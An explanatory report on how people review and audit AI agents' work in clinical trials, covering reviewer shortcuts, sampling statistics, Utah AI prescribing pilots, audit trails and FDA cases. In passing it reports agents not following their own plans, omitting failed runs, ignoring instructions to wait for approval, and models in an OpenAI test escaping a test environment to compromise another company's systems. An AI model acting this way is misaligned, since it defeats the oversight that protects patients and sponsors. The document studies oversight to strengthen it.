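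Combining good components can give poor results. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) cites research on medical systems made up of several agents. Agents that rarely invented facts when tested alone did so at rates approaching 14% when they worked in a chain, because errors early in the chain led later agents to make things up.

An agent's early errors are hard to find by checking its final steps. Suppose an agent links a patient to the wrong hospital stay, then correctly reads the platelet count from that stay, compares it with the protocol and summarizes the comparison. A reviewer who checks only the comparison will find nothing wrong.

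Agents correct some of their own errors, so the simple formula is too pessimistic. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a lead agent and several other agents on three experiments. The lead agent introduced 45% to 61% of all errors and caught 41% to 48% of all errors, including many of its own. The person caught 12% of the other agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26% in the third. The researchers identified corrections from the record of the team's interactions, so these figures probably omit errors that nobody noticed.

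Reviewers can miss errors even when they are shown every step of an agent's work. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when they saw the usual long list of steps and summaries. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

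### How software developers oversee agents

Software developers have used agents for longer than most clinical researchers, so their habits are a useful warning. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, held in July and August 2025. Most used agents daily. They put considerable effort into writing instructions and planning with the agent, but rarely watched it work. Afterwards they had to review a large amount of code that they had not written and understood less well than their own. Each time the agent fixed something, they had to review the code again, because the fix might have changed other parts.

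They coped by taking shortcuts. The last column gives a likely counterpart in a trial.

| Shortcut | What developers did | Counterpart in a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the plan | Reviewed the agent's plan and assumed the code followed it | Approve an analysis plan and assume the program follows it |
| Rely on tests | Read the test results instead of the code | Accept tables because the automatic checks passed |
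| Skim | Glanced at summaries and the names of functions | Glance at a list of 30 patients with one-line explanations |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar ground | Accepted code in a language or library they did not know well | A physician accepts statistical code, or a statistician accepts a medical classification |

Relying on an agent's plan can fail, as it did in the Moorfields experiment, where an agent wrote a sound plan and then didn't follow it. Reviewers also tended to give two agents the same task and trust the result more if the agents agreed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of AI research agents, reports that models trained on similar data share errors. In one test, a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much evidence as two independent votes.

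One developer avoided these shortcuts and read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's knowledge of the code. An investigator is in a similar position when a patient or an inspector asks about a decision.

The study shows that experienced developers use these shortcuts, but it doesn't measure how often they do or how many errors they miss as a result. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers also mostly gave agents small tasks, which are easier to review than a long analysis. Trials have written procedures and separate quality checks that many software teams lack, and these may catch some errors that a hurried reviewer misses. But trial staff often have fewer automatic tests, and they can't undo a wrong dose the way developers can fix a bug with an update. Trial staff will probably be tempted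 by the same shortcuts, but their error rate can't be inferred from this study.

### How a better agent can make its reviewer worse

The number of errors that remain after review depends on the agent as well as the reviewer:

errors left = outputs × error rate × share missed

Suppose an agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs and the reviewer catches 70% of them, leaving six. The sponsor then switches to an agent that makes only five errors in 1,000 outputs. The reviewer, who now rarely finds anything, pays less attention and catches 30%, leaving 3.5 errors on average. The table shows three variations. All the rates are invented.

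| Situation | Outputs | Errors made | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 1,000 | 20 | 70% | 6 |
| Much better agent, less attentive reviewer | 1,000 | 5 | 30% | 3.5 |
| Much better agent, no reviewer | 1,000 | 5 | 0% | 5 |
| Slightly better agent, less attentive reviewer | 1,000 | 10 | 30% | 7 |
| Much better agent with three times the work | 3,000 | 15 | 30% | 10.5 |

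With the much better agent, fewer errors reach patients even though the reviewer has become less effective and now prevents 1.5 errors instead of 14. In this example, the better agent with no reviewer would still leave fewer errors than the original agent with a good reviewer.

A better agent reduces the number of errors left after review only if the improvement is large enough. If the agent's error rate halves but the reviewer's attention falls by as much, more errors can remain than before. The same can happen if the sponsor gives the better agent three times as much work, as one would expect a company to do.

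A sponsor cannot tell from the number of rejected outputs whether a reviewer is catching most errors or missing most of them. A reviewer who catches 30% of five errors and one who catches 75% of two errors both reject 1.5 outputs on average. The formula also counts every error equally, regardless of severity.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from many of the same mechanisms. They argue that current agents push people out of the loop, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user has to do her own work while supervising the agent, and the more she relies on it, the less she practises the skills she needs to supervise it. They add that if developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success, tired users may end up training agents to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

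One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often partway through a long plan.

People still have a formal role in healthcare work done by AI agents. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and others in the United States in late 2025 and found that agents operate under near-total human oversight. It is less clear what that oversight adds.

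*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model made little use of its better diagnoses, which is the opposite of automation bias.

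Reviewers also miss many errors when no AI is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an experiment in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors in a paper, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors. Agents may make this problem worse, but since it exists without them, a fair test of an agent would compare its reviewed output with the reviewed output of people.

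There is also good evidence that review can help. In Parikh's trial, staff who checked an AI's answers were more accurate than the AI alone or staff working without it. At Dana-Farber, research assistants withheld nearly a quarter of the AI-triggered emails, mostly because of factors the models were not designed to include.

A randomised trial shows that reviewers' attention can be improved. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. They planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each case. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

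The ratings were the average of judgements by three other language models. The researchers had planted the errors, so these models had no particular reason to make the same ones. In practice, other models may make the same mistake as the agent, and the light could then be green when it should be red. The benefit in a real trial may therefore be smaller.

None of these experiments tests whether people get worse at supervising agents after months or years of doing it, because the physicians took part for little more than an hour. There is strong evidence for the more modest claim that people approve many outputs they have not properly evaluated. A reviewer may still help, and is most likely to if she checks the original records, as the assistants at Dana-Farber did, because an agent's summary may contain no sign of the agent's mistakes.

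## Setting up a review that catches errors

In VITAL, Burugupalli and colleagues state that oversight is effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and opportunity to act in time. For example, an investigator who signs an agent's list of eligible patients can prevent harm only if she can see a mistake, has the authority to reject a patient, and gets the list before the first dose. To meet these conditions, a sponsor has to decide where the agent's work pauses for review, who reviews it, what the reviewer sees, how long she has and what she can halt. The sponsor then has to measure how many errors she catches.

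### Where work should stop

A review gate is a point at which work stops until a named person approves, changes or rejects it. Burugupalli and colleagues describe two ways to misplace a gate. If it comes too late, the reviewer may reject an implausible recommendation but cannot tell that the agent missed a record many steps earlier. If it comes too early, the reviewer approves a plan but has little control over what the agent does next.

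Their own epidemiology example may have this kind of gap, because it has no gate between the analysis plan and the final report. Many of the errors in the Moorfields experiment arose at that stage. A team with a similar workflow should add a gate there for someone to check the number of participants and compare the program with the plan.

The anticoagulant trial could have three gates for recruitment:

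1. Before the search, the investigator compares the agent's list of questions with the protocol. A missing question, like those behind most of the withheld emails at Dana-Farber, is easier to spot here than in the answers.
2. Before anyone contacts a patient, a coordinator checks the patient's record, because nobody can take back a message.
3. Before random assignment, the investigator confirms eligibility from the original documents.

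For an agent that compares trial designs, Burugupalli and colleagues put review gates on the assumptions and the weights given to competing goals, as well as the final design. Reviewing the weights makes sense because they can largely determine which design ranks highest.

Adding review gates can backfire because of approval fatigue. A sponsor can test each gate by trying to name an error that it would catch and the others would miss. If nobody can think of one, the gate is probably unnecessary.

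### Choosing the reviewer and showing her the evidence

The reviewer has to know enough to recognise a wrong answer without the agent's help. A physician can judge whether a drug caused a bleed but may overlook a wrong threshold in the code, and a statistician may do the reverse. Some outputs therefore need two reviewers. The mammogram experiment showed that experience alone doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch errors, so it is safer to test candidates on outputs with known errors.

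The evidence on the screen should make the likely errors visible. Burugupalli and colleagues identified several failures that a plausible result could hide. An agent that ranks hospitals may work around missing data without reporting it, so the reviewer needs to see which hospitals have missing data. An agent may also attribute slow enrolment to the hospitals when the eligibility criteria are the problem, so she needs to see how many candidates failed each criterion. To check a platelet count, she needs the laboratory report, with the patient's name and the date, next to the agent's value.

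A clearer display can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate, so a sponsor should test a new display on outputs with known errors before relying on it.

### Deciding which outputs people read

A person can properly review only a limited amount in the time available. The Duke Clinical Research Institute brief lists three alternatives to having people review every output: sending outputs to a person based on their risk, sending them based on the system's uncertainty, or having supervisory AI agents check the main system's work and alert a person when that work crosses a preset threshold. The brief gives no measurements of how well any of these works.

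The table compares these options with full review, random sampling and independent repetition.

| Method | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | A person sees every output | Attention lapses, and the review may take longer than the original work |
| Random sampling | It gives a fair estimate of the error rate for little effort | Most errors are outside the sample |
| Escalation by risk | People spend their time where an error would do most harm | An output with too low a rating gets little attention |
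| Escalation by uncertainty | People spend their time on the hard cases | Confident mistakes never reach a person |
| Independent repetition | It needs no reference answer, and a disagreement shows where to look | Both attempts can contain the same mistake |
| Second AI as first checker | It can read everything and does not get tired | It may miss the same errors as the agent, and people may stop looking at what it passes |

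Full review is still the right choice when there are few outputs and an error could do serious harm. If the anticoagulant trial enrols 600 people over two years, investigators across all its sites have to confirm a total of about six eligible patients a week.

Escalation by risk depends on how each use is rated. The Duke brief puts document drafting and summaries in its lowest tier, tools that inform trial operations or analyses in the middle, and tools that directly affect endpoints, conclusions about cause and effect, or decisions facing patients at the top. It warns that sponsors who treat all three tiers alike delay harmless tools. It counts searching hospital records for possible participants as low risk, whereas VITAL rates any agent that affects eligibility as at least high risk.

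If an investigator rechecks every patient on an AI agent's list, a wrongly listed patient takes up some of her time. But nobody rechecks the patients the agent left out, so wrongful omissions need to be rated and checked separately.

Some evidence supports having people review the cases an AI agent is least certain about. The AI system tested on the DELIVER heart failure trial agreed with the events committee more often when it was confident. But that result doesn't show how many errors the committee would catch if it read only the uncertain cases. An agent that misreads a platelet count of 57 as 75 may report the number with complete confidence, so someone should also read a random sample of the confident outputs.

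A sponsor using independent repetition can test how independent the two attempts are by running both on cases with known answers and counting how often both get the same case wrong. If this happens much more often than chance would predict, their agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is correct.

The same test is useful for an AI checker, which also needs access to the source documents. Burugupalli and colleagues think automated checks can make review cheaper to extend and more resilient, but should not replace experts where outputs influence decisions about a drug's development. The Duke brief adds that supervisory agents can make the system more complex and fragile, and that they need to be studied themselves.

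These methods work better in combination. In the anticoagulant trial, the investigator could confirm every eligible patient, an AI checker could read all the rejections, and a coordinator could read the rejections the checker flags plus a random sample of the rest.

### What a clean sample shows

If a share p of all outputs is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n outputs contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, this has to be 0.05 or less, which gives

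n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The table shows the result for several error rates. The last column is based on an assumed 20 seconds per output, as in the earlier coordinator example.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Sample needed | Time to read it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 20 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 17 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 166 hours |

Suppose a coordinator reads 300 outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, this would happen only 4.9% of the time, so the true rate is probably below 1%. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After n outputs without an error, the upper limit for the error rate is about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

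This reasoning holds only if the reviewer notices every error in the sample. The physicians editing AI-drafted replies missed two thirds of errors. A reviewer who missed as many would need a sample of about 900 to have a 95% chance of noticing at least one error when 1% of outputs are wrong. If she found nothing in 300, the true error rate could still be close to 3%.

The sample also has to be random, and the errors have to be independent of one another. If one hospital's laboratory uses an unusual name for platelets, the agent may get every count from that hospital wrong and every other count right. A sample taken mostly from other hospitals would show few of these errors. The coordinator should check some outputs from each hospital, and check more after the data or the software changes.

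Small samples are least useful for finding rare, serious errors. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 judgements, of which 100 contain a harmless mistake and two would put a patient with a dangerously low platelet count on the drug. A random sample of 300 will contain about three of the harmless mistakes, but has only a 6% chance of containing either of the dangerous ones. The coordinator would have to read about 7,800 judgements to have a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous mistake, and might well still miss the other.

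Sampling can therefore show roughly how often an agent is wrong, but it can't protect individual patients. To protect them, someone has to read every output in which a serious error could occur. In this example, that means reading the platelet count of each patient about to enter the trial, which leaves far fewer outputs to check.

An AI checker makes the remaining errors harder to find by sampling. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong and the checker flags 80 of them, only about 0.2% of the outputs it passes are wrong. That is good for patients, but a person has to read about 1,500 of the passed outputs for a 95% chance of finding an error, compared with about 300 outputs without the checker.

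### The power to stop the work

A reviewer who finds a serious error must be able to stop the agent as well as reject the output. If the agent has misread one hospital's platelet counts, rejecting its output for one patient doesn't correct its output for the others. Burugupalli and colleagues recommend testing whether the controls for approving, pausing and ending a run still work in long runs.

Telling the agent to wait for approval is a weak control, because the agent may not comply. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how developers build agents, describes mandatory approval and interruption as constraints that the agent cannot bypass. In the anticoagulant trial, the agent's account could lack permission to enrol anyone, so that enrolment requires the investigator's own login.

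Even technical barriers can fail. Burugupalli and colleagues cite a test at OpenAI in which models exploited an unknown flaw in an internal server, reached the internet and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They conclude that sponsors should treat both instructions and closed test environments as fallible.

The reviewer also needs her employer's permission to stop the agent. A coordinator who stops an agent a week before the database closes will delay other people's work, and she may hesitate if she has to justify it to a manager first. The sponsor can state in writing beforehand that any reviewer may stop the agent, and specify which tasks people will then do by hand and who decides when the agent may restart.

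### Measuring what reviewers catch

A sponsor can plant known errors and count how many a reviewer finds, because the number of rejected outputs doesn't measure how many errors she misses.

Suppose a month's outputs include 20 planted errors. The reviewer finds 14 of them, or 70%, and also finds seven real errors. If she catches real errors at the same rate, there were about ten, and she missed about three. With only 20 planted errors, this estimate is rough (the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate is 46% to 88%), but it improves as results from more months are added.

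Planted errors need some precautions:

- They should resemble mistakes the agent has made in testing, such as swapped digits, the wrong hospital stay, or a serious side effect missing from a draft. If they are easier to spot than real errors, the reviewer will look better than she is.
- Some of the unusual values should be correct, so that the sponsor can count false alarms too.
- They belong in a copy of the outputs, and software has to remove them even if the reviewer approves them. No planted value should be able to reach the trial database or a patient.
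- Reviewers should know that the sponsor plants errors but not when.

Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, because it gives them something to find more often. This helps if the sponsor plants errors throughout the year. If the sponsor plants them only in an annual test, reviewers may do much better during the test than during the rest of the year.

A reviewer can also record her own judgement before she sees the agent's. This makes her judgement independent evidence, which it may not be if she sees the agent's first. The method takes about as long as doing the work without an agent, so it suits difficult judgements, such as whether a drug caused a bleed. For routine outputs, reviewing a random sample is enough.

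The sponsor should record the reviewer's first answer, the agent's answer and the reviewer's final answer. For cases where a panel has determined the right answer, the sponsor can count how often she changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Many changes from right to wrong suggest automation bias. If she almost never corrects a wrong first answer, the agent isn't helping her much, and writing down her view first may have made her more reluctant to change it.

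If the measurements show that a reviewer misses most errors, telling her to be more careful probably won't be enough. The sponsor can give her fewer outputs to review or better evidence, or take the task away from the agent.

### How Utah loosens review in stages

A sponsor may want to review less as an agent proves reliable. Utah is trying this in ordinary care, using agreements that temporarily suspend some state rules so companies can test AI that prescribes medication.

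Nolla Health began a one-year pilot on 5 October 2026 in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and it does not handle severe acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. The company's medical adviser told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that these are roughly the next 500 after the first 100. After the second stage, physicians review a sample each week.

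Two other pilots, Doctronic's and Legion's, only renew existing prescriptions, in Legion's case for psychiatric medication. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms, and the Utah Department of Commerce has summarised Legion's.

| Company | Physician approves beforehand | Physician reviews every case afterwards | Later review | Result required to move on |
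|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla | 100 patients | About 500 patients | Weekly sample | No pass mark reported |
| Doctronic | 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Measures named, but no pass marks |
| Legion | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Agreement above 98%, then above 99% |

The biggest change comes at the second stage, when physicians still read every case but only after the prescription has gone out, so they can no longer prevent the first dose. For an acne cream, a review within a day is probably soon enough. Doctronic's list of drugs includes the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, and the shortest renewal lasts 30 days. Under a monthly review, a patient could finish the tablets before anyone noticed that the renewal was unsafe. With a sample of 5% to 10%, most unsafe renewals would never get a routine review. Pharmacists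 can refer any renewal to a physician, and the system is supposed to pass on risky cases automatically, which should catch some of them.

By the rule of three, finding no serious errors in 100 patients would show only that the true rate of such errors is probably below 3%. After 600 patients, the limit would be 0.5%, or one patient in 200. For Doctronic, the limit would be 1.2% after the first stage and 0.24% after the second. These limits may be acceptable for acne creams, but they are high for anticoagulants.

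Legion's pass marks are an improvement, but they are less strict than they look. Agreement above 98% in 250 requests allows up to four disagreements. If the AI's true rate of agreement with physicians were 97%, it would still pass in about 13% of attempts. The agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally. Legion's system has to refer patients with signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy to a clinician, but missing one of those signs would count the same as a disagreement over the length of a renewal.

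Doctronic's early results show why the definition of agreement matters. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. This second review could only raise the figure. A fairer test would also have the second physician review some of the approved renewals.

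The physicians who reviewed these cases work with Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. Doctronic had also graded its disagreements with physicians by severity, and none was worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Grading by severity is more informative than an agreement rate, but someone outside the company should do it.

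The AI declined to renew 28% of prescriptions, and physicians thought it was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it referred to a physician for clinical reasons. A co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more. That might well help patients, but the adjusted system would approve cases that the tested version had sent to a physician. The earlier results would provide little evidence about those cases, so physicians should again approve them in advance until there are enough to judge how well the system handles them.

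Fierce Healthcare also reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in the second stage, whereas the agreement requires a review of every one. If physicians read 100 cases instead of 1,000 and found no serious errors, they could conclude only that the rate of serious errors is below about 3%, instead of about 0.3%.

A better rule would base each step on the rate of serious errors that the people in charge will accept. If they will accept at most 1% before they stop approving each case in advance, they need 299 cases without a serious error. If they will accept at most 0.1% before they start reviewing only a sample, they need 2,995. They have to decide in advance where the count starts, because if it can restart after every error, the system will eventually produce 299 clean cases by luck. They also need evidence from planted errors that the reviewers would have noticed a serious mistake.

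Someone outside the company should decide whether it has met the conditions. Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started, and called for its suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) responds to a letter signed by 11 of the board's 14 members. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board, according to Fierce Healthcare.

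A trial's sponsor should also decide beforehand when to make review stricter again. Good reasons would be a serious error, a new version of the language model, a change to the eligibility criteria, or a fall in the share of errors that reviewers catch. For decisions that put a participant directly at risk, such as eligibility for an anticoagulant, a run of good results is not enough to justify replacing the investigator's approval of each decision with review of a sample.

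## Keeping the record and correcting errors after sign-off

Even a good review misses some errors, and a team may discover one months after the sponsor has signed the trial's report. The team then has to work out what the agent did, what the reviewer saw and which other results contain the same mistake. Lee and colleagues warn that gaps in the record come to light at an audit or inspection, when it may be too late to reconstruct the decision.

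### What to keep

An execution record is the log of an agent's inputs, sources, steps, tool calls, versions and outputs. Burugupalli and colleagues list the minimum that should be recorded for each run. Lee and colleagues add the protocol version and the name of the person who authorised the result, with the time and their reasons. The table applies these lists to the anticoagulant trial's analysis restricted to participants who took their medication as instructed.

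| What to keep | Example |
|---|---|
| Who started the run, and why | The programmer's name and the request for this analysis |
| Instructions | The full prompt, the agent's standing instructions, and the version of the protocol and the statistical analysis plan |
| Sources | A frozen, dated copy of the trial data |
| Versions | The language model, the agent software and the statistical packages |
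| Steps | Plans, tool calls with their settings, and what each tool returned |
| Failures | Crashed programs, retries, and actions that a safeguard blocked |
| Output | The final program, its list of participants, and the tables |
| Review | What the reviewer opened and changed, her decision, her name, the time and her reasons |
| Later use | Every table, report and article that relies on the output |

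The review entry should include the screen or file the reviewer had in front of her. If an error turns up later, the sponsor needs to know whether she overlooked it or never had a chance to see it.

The record should include failed runs because an agent may not mention them, as happened after a crash in the Moorfields experiment. If an agent tried twelve versions of an analysis and reported one, readers need to know about the other eleven.

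The agent should not be able to edit its own log. Burugupalli and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logs, in which any later change leaves a trace, and want developers to design the logging before anyone uses the agent for real work. The sponsor must also limit who can read the log, since it may contain patients' details or reveal who received which drug. EMA's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) gives a similar warning about blinding and audit trails.

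### Audit trails and electronic signatures

An audit trail is a secure, time-stamped record that the computer keeps of every entry, change and deletion. FDA's rule on electronic records and signatures, 21 CFR Part 11, requires one in the United States. Under *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* (eCFR), a change must not obscure earlier entries, and companies must keep the trail at least as long as the record it covers.

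EMA expects the audit trail to show the old and new values, who made the change, when and, where applicable, why. Its guideline covers AI that screens patients, codes side effects or adjudicates events, but sets no special requirements for AI, which may come in a future annex.

An audit trail alone is not enough to reconstruct an agent's work. For example, it may show that a platelet count of 75 entered the database at 2:14 a.m. and which account entered it, but not which laboratory report the agent misread. Burugupalli and colleagues found that existing guidelines often mention audit trails, but few define how to reconstruct an agent's intermediate steps. A sponsor can make these steps traceable by attaching the agent's run number to each entry. The agent also needs its own account, because if it uses a coordinator's login, the trail attributes its work to her.

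An electronic signature means less than many signers may assume. eCFR's *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations* requires a signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. EMA expects the system to establish who signed, prevent that person from denying it later, and make the signature visibly invalid if anyone changes the document. The signature is therefore good evidence that a particular person approved a particular version at a particular time, but not that the content is correct or that the signer read it.

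Under the EMA guideline, an investigator who signs off trial data confirms that the data are accurate and complete, among other things. The agency thinks one signature just before the database closes will rarely be enough, and that signing in batches defeats the purpose of a timely and thorough review. If the time stamps show that an investigator approved 30 patients' data within one minute, an inspector can tell that she did not compare 30 platelet counts with the laboratory reports.

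### Why a second run may give a different answer

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually chooses one with some randomness. A different word early in a run can lead to a different search, and then to a different program. Turning the randomness off reduces this variation, but small rounding differences on the provider's computers can still change a word. The provider may also replace the model, and the hospital may add new results to its records overnight.

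A saved prompt records what someone asked for, but running it again produces a new analysis, as the repeat runs in the Moorfields experiment showed. A saved program normally gives the same numbers every time if the data and software versions are the same. In VITAL's epidemiology example, one of the tests is to rerun the agent's notebook, a file that combines code with results.

The difference grows with time. EU law requires sponsors and investigators to keep a trial's essential documents for at least 25 years, and nobody can count on a commercial language model being available for that long.

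A reproducible result can still be wrong, because a program with the wrong threshold will give the same wrong answer every time. The prompt is still worth keeping, because it helps to explain the mistake and to find other runs that used the same instructions. When the output is a text or a judgement, there may be no program to rerun. The team then has to keep the output itself and the exact source passages the agent retrieved.

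### What Decision2Care records

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Decision2Care, an agent for emergency and intensive care whose decisions a reviewer can follow one at a time. At each step, a model receives a question with a fixed set of answers, such as which examination to do next, and returns a probability for each answer rather than writing text. Conventional software then applies fixed rules, such as ordering a laboratory test if the probability that the patient needs it is at least 0.5.

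The log contains the question, the patient information available at that point, the probability of each option, the rule the software applied, the resulting action and the finding that came back. One patient had abdominal pain shortly after surgery to remove the gallbladder. From the history alone, the model gave a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder, even though the gallbladder had been removed, and 0.05 to the correct diagnosis, a blood clot in the lungs. The probability of a clot was 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and rose to 0.96 after a CT scan of the chest.

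Reviewers can also repeat a decision with one result removed. When the researchers left out the pancreatic enzyme tests from pancreatitis cases that had them, accuracy fell by 54 percentage points. Leaving out any other source of information made no difference. Such a comparison is better evidence of what the diagnoses depended on than an agent's own explanation, which may omit the finding that determined the diagnosis.

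Decision2Care diagnosed 86.5% of 546 emergency admissions correctly. Three versions of a conventional language model agent scored between 86.1% and 91.7%, so the clearer record may come with some loss of accuracy. However, one disease accounted for more than half of the gap between Decision2Care and the two best versions. Of the 269 diagnoses in which Decision2Care was confident, four were wrong. Bao and colleagues traced each of the four to a single imaging report that had sharply raised the agent's confidence. When they repeated the diagnoses without that report, three of the four were correct.

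The evaluation ran the agent on old records, and nobody has yet tested whether clinicians who use its log catch more errors or treat patients better. The probabilities show which option the model ranked highest but not why. Repeated requests do not return identical answers, so the saved log is the only reliable evidence of what the model first returned. The design could record whether a patient meets each eligibility criterion, but it suits writing an analysis program less well because the agent can't choose the program from a short list.

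### Correcting a signed report

Suppose the anticoagulant trial, with 600 participants, has ended. The sponsor has signed the clinical study report and sent it to the regulator, and a journal has published the results. Three months later, a statistician working on a follow-up analysis counts 520 participants who took their medication as instructed, while the report has 534. The agent had written the faulty condition described earlier, so 14 people who missed exactly 20% of their doses stayed in. (All the numbers in this case are invented.)

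The first step is to contain the error. The statistician tells the sponsor the same day. The sponsor tells everyone to stop using the analysis, pauses the agent's work on similar programs, and protects the logs from automatic deletion. Nobody repairs the program yet, because that could overwrite the evidence. A physician considers whether the error puts any patient at risk now, for example because a new trial relies on the result.

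The team then looks for everything that used the faulty list of participants, and finds two tables, a figure, the report's summary and the journal article. It also searches for other runs with the same instructions or the same version of the agent, because those runs may have written the same condition into another trial's program.

For the reanalysis, a programmer who has not seen the agent's code uses the plan to select the participants and also gets 520. The team corrects only that condition in the original program. Everyone already knows the results, so further improvements would raise the suspicion that the team was choosing the answer it preferred.

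| | Clots on the new drug | Clots on the existing drug | Ratio of the two risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed report | 13 of 268 (4.9%) | 13 of 266 (4.9%) | 0.99 |
| Corrected analysis | 13 of 260 (5.0%) | 11 of 260 (4.2%) | 1.18 |

In the signed report, the two drugs prevented clots equally well. After the correction, the risk of a clot is 18% higher with the new drug. With only 24 clots in total, this difference could easily be due to chance, but a regulator would still want to know about it.

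The sponsor is accountable for the report, so it leads the notifications.

| Who has to know | Who tells them | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Sponsor | A corrected report with both results and the cause of the error |
| Investigators | Sponsor | The corrected results, especially if one of them signed the report |
| Ethics committee | Sponsor or investigator, depending on local rules | An explanation, if the error affects participants' safety or rights, or what the team told them |
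| Journal | Authors | A request for a correction, or for a retraction if the conclusions no longer hold |
| Public trial registry | Sponsor | Corrected results, if the faulty ones are there |

In the EU, the sponsor must also decide whether the error is a serious breach, one likely to significantly affect participants' safety and rights or the reliability of the data. If so, the sponsor must notify the authorities within seven days of becoming aware of the breach. A contractor that finds the error should therefore tell the sponsor at once, without waiting for the reanalysis.

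To correct a signed report, the sponsor issues a new version with new signatures and a description of the change, and keeps the old version unedited and readable.

Finally, the sponsor finds out why nobody noticed the error. According to the record, the reviewer saw the total of 534 and a summary that quoted the plan's rule correctly, but no list of the participants at the threshold. Asking her to be more careful would therefore achieve little. The sponsor adds a list of those participants to her screen and puts invented participants who missed exactly 20% of their doses into the agent's test data. The sponsor puts the agent back into use only after it passes the new test.

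### Cases that have reached the authorities

The clearest official case of unreviewed work by AI agents comes from drug manufacturing. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter to a Michigan company that made homeopathic products, including some for shingles and genital herpes. The company told inspectors that it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA's rules and to create its product specifications, procedures and production records. FDA cited it for failing to review these documents. The company had also distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, and replied that it had not known this was required because the AI agent never told it.

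The company has since stopped production. If it starts again, FDA requires an authorised person in its quality unit to review and clear anything an AI agent produces. AI was only part of the problem; the inspectors also found insects and filth in the building.

NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts this as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises life sciences companies that they remain fully responsible for errors and omissions in anything AI produces for them. No FDA warning letter appears to concern AI in a clinical trial, although FDA does not publish every inspection finding.

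The 2024 Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies also arose outside clinical trials, and involved software that summarised patients' records in at least four hospital systems. According to Lee and colleagues, doctors and nurses relied on these summaries although nobody had independently verified the advertised rate of "hallucinations", or invented statements. The state acted under consumer protection law, so a vendor can face enforcement over its accuracy claims even where no law deals specifically with AI. The case was about advertising, and it does not establish how often the summaries were wrong or whether they harmed anyone.

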